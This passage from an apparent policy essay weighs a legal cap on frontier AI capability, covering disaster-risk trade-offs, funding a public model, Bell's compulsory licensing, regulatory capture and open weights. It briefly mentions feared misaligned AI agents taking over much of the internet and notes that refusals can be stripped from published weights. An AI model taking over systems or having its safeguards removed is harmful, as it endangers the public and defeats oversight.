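| 60-day waits | 126 days | 3.5 million | 0.04 points | 3.5 points |
| A two-year slowdown | 2 years | 20 million | 0.24 points | 20 points |
| Indexed cap, 5 points a year | 4.8 years | 48 million | 0.6 points | 48 points |
| Fixed cap for 20 years | 20 years | 200 million | 2.4 points | Impossible |

The first row uses Gould and Bostock's estimate for Amodei's proposal. The third row assumes that the cures need a model 29 points better than today's. That gain would take one year at the recent pace and 5.8 years under a ceiling that rises 5 points a year.

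People who agree about AI's medical benefits can still disagree completely about a cap, because they differ on how bad an AI disaster could be. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a two-year slowdown would cut this to 9%, should readily accept the slowdown. If the worst disaster they fear is on the scale of a great war, they should reject it unless it cuts the risk by at least 20 percentage points.

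The assumption about medicine probably overstates the losses from a cap. Drugs still need trials, factories and doctors, and the public model might find many of the cures by itself. If half of the benefits were available below the cap, every break-even figure would halve. But a cap could also raise the risk, as the limit on the leader did in Gan's simulations. In that case, $\Delta p$ would be negative and no delay would be worthwhile.

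A cap adopted only to keep advice equal is harder to justify this way. Unfair lawsuits and lost trades do damage but rarely kill anyone, so most of the case has to rest on the chance that someone uses better AI to take power permanently. If permanent tyranny over everyone is a tenth as bad as everyone's death, the two-year slowdown must lower the probability of tyranny by 2.4 percentage points to be justified. That might be reasonable for a short delay, but a fixed cap over 20 years would have to lower it by 24 points, which is much harder to believe.

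### Who would pay for the next public model

Investors fund frontier AI because they expect its owners to sell something nobody else has. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, while preparing to go public, has boasted of a total market worth $30 trillion. If every company had to sell the same model, competition would push the price towards the cost of running it, leaving little money to develop a better one.

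Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028. Experiments, failed attempts and salaries would add to that. If they brought the total to five times that amount, the next public model would cost $33 billion a year to develop, or about $97 per American. Giving every American a $20-a-month plan would cost $82 billion a year at retail prices, more than twice as much. Developing the model might therefore be cheaper than providing it, and several countries could share the development cost.

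Taxes are the simplest way to fund the public advisor. The government would hire a developer, pay its costs and own the result. But the budget would depend on each year's politics, and a legislature that cut it would also freeze an indexed cap. The developer would have little reason to keep its costs down if the government always covered them.

Companies that build paid services on the public model would pay licence fees, while everyone else could still use it for free. A 10% fee would need $330 billion in annual sales to raise $33 billion a year, so the fees would probably have to supplement taxes at first. The regulator should not depend on the same fees, because it might hesitate to punish a company that pays a large share of its budget.

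A prize would go to the first developer whose model passed the safety tests and reached the next level of capability. The public pays nothing for failures, but developers have to risk their own money. If four equally good companies each spend $33 billion and only one can win, each expects a quarter of the prize, so it has to be worth at least

$$4 \times \$33\text{ billion} = \$132\text{ billion}.$$

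The public would pay for four development programmes to get one model. Today investors pay for that duplication and hope to recover the cost from sales.

Small prizes would not be enough, as the Navier–Stokes problem shows. The official award for solving it is $1 million, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's effort cost "millions of dollars". The company says it doesn't intend to claim the award. It wanted to show how fast its models were improving. Such publicity is valuable mainly to a company that will be allowed to sell its next model.

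The same is probably true of some free access. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers ChatGPT Plus to as many as 200,000 researchers, worth about $48 million a year at retail prices. The company can treat that as an investment in future customers. If a cap removed the profits, the government might have to take over such schemes as well.

A public contract seems the best way to fund the next model, since it avoids paying for losing entries and doesn't depend on the prospect of large profits. Prizes would suit smaller goals that many teams can afford to attempt, such as halving the cost of running the public model.

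### What happened when Bell had to share

Compulsory licensing gives some evidence of what happens when a dominant company has to share its technology. In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephone network, settled a government antitrust case. It agreed to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties and to stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

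*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared how often later inventions cited Bell's patents and similar patents from other companies. Bell's patents led to more follow-on invention after the settlement, but only outside telecommunications, and young and small companies accounted for much of the increase. Within telecommunications, Bell still owned the network and the main equipment maker, so free patents were of little use to a rival with no customers.

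Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, found a similar effect in chemistry. After the United States let American firms use German-owned patents during the First World War, patenting by American inventors rose by about 20% in the affected fields, although the full effect took years to appear.

These results support universal access much more than the cap. Bell's licensees could improve on its inventions and sell the improvements, but under a cap, a company that improved the public model beyond the permitted level would be breaking the law. The evidence suggests that wide access would produce many new products and methods, as long as small companies could reach customers. It does not suggest that banning stronger models would increase invention.

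A patent has to describe the invention, whereas AI companies keep their best methods secret. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts that produced them, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) criticises the company's lack of transparency. A similar order for AI would have to make companies disclose training methods or weights, not just let others use them. Bell could also keep funding research from telephone bills. Requiring an AI company to share every future model is much riskier than requiring a company to share a stock of patents once, because the AI company might decide not to build the next model.

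### Capture and open weights

Cutting the number of competitors also helps the ones that remain. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said that state rules were damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture means an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks also used the term for the legislation Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November 2026 sequel to the September essay.

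The worry about start-ups is reasonable whatever Anthropic's motives are. If inspections and legal work cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.5% of annual sales at a company that sells $10 billion and half at one that sells $100 million, so the larger company may be glad to pay.

Karpf shares the suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion, that government should regulate the industry more aggressively instead of letting it write its own rules. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, yet sees a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic. The main example is embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who work beside its staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for those jobs, and matching that pay with money from the industry's own funders would leave them hardly independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship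 with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen.

The leading company would have little reason to want a strict cap, since it would lose its lead. But companies would lobby for the contract to supply the public advisor, which would go to one company and might bring the right to work above the cap. A government could reduce the danger by paying evaluators properly from public money, barring them for some years from joining companies they have inspected, and buying each new public model from whichever bidder does best on secret tests.

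Opponents of limits on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, argue that these models help competition and safety research. A start-up or university that has the weights doesn't depend on a large company's prices or permission, and safety researchers can examine the inside of the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should ask how much risk these models add beyond the risk from closed models and web searches. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded the same year that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended monitoring instead.

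That conclusion is out of date now that GLM 5.3 can build working attacks on Firefox. But the argument about competition is still good, and a cap doesn't have to ban open weights below the ceiling. However, people can strip the refusals from published weights, so the highest capability level that is safe to publish is lower than the highest that is safe to offer as a monitored service. If the government insists that the public advisor be open-weight and that nobody have anything better, it has to set the cap for everyone at the lower level.

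### Competition below the cap

Some supporters of slower AI progress think it could speed up the use of AI. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If a better model comes out every two months, a hospital that spends a year testing one is six models behind when it finishes. Under a cap, its test results would stay useful for longer, and it could train staff on a system that would still be current the next year.

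A company could offer the same stability by promising to support one model for several years, so this benefit alone doesn't justify a law. Preventing accidents is a better reason for a cap. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After a disaster like that, hospitals and banks might stop using AI for longer than any of the proposed waiting periods.

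Companies below the cap could still compete on price, speed, privacy and the tools they build around the model. They could also sell narrow systems that exceed the public advisor in one field, where the law allows it. The telephone network is an encouraging precedent. In 1968 American regulators let customers connect equipment that Bell had not made, and independent companies then sold answering machines, fax machines and modems for Bell's lines. An AI regulator would similarly have to guarantee every company access to the public model on the same terms.

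Price competition could make up for some of the research that a cap delays. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost $5.2 million at the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the same number of tokens would cost $400,000 after one year and about $31,000 after two, within reach of a university department. A capped model might not be good enough to solve that problem, but researchers could afford to try it on thousands of others.

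Those falling prices depend partly on better algorithms, which also make a training threshold less effective over time. MIRI's limits on algorithm research would protect the threshold, but they would also raise the price of the public advisor and restrict one of the main ways companies could still compete.
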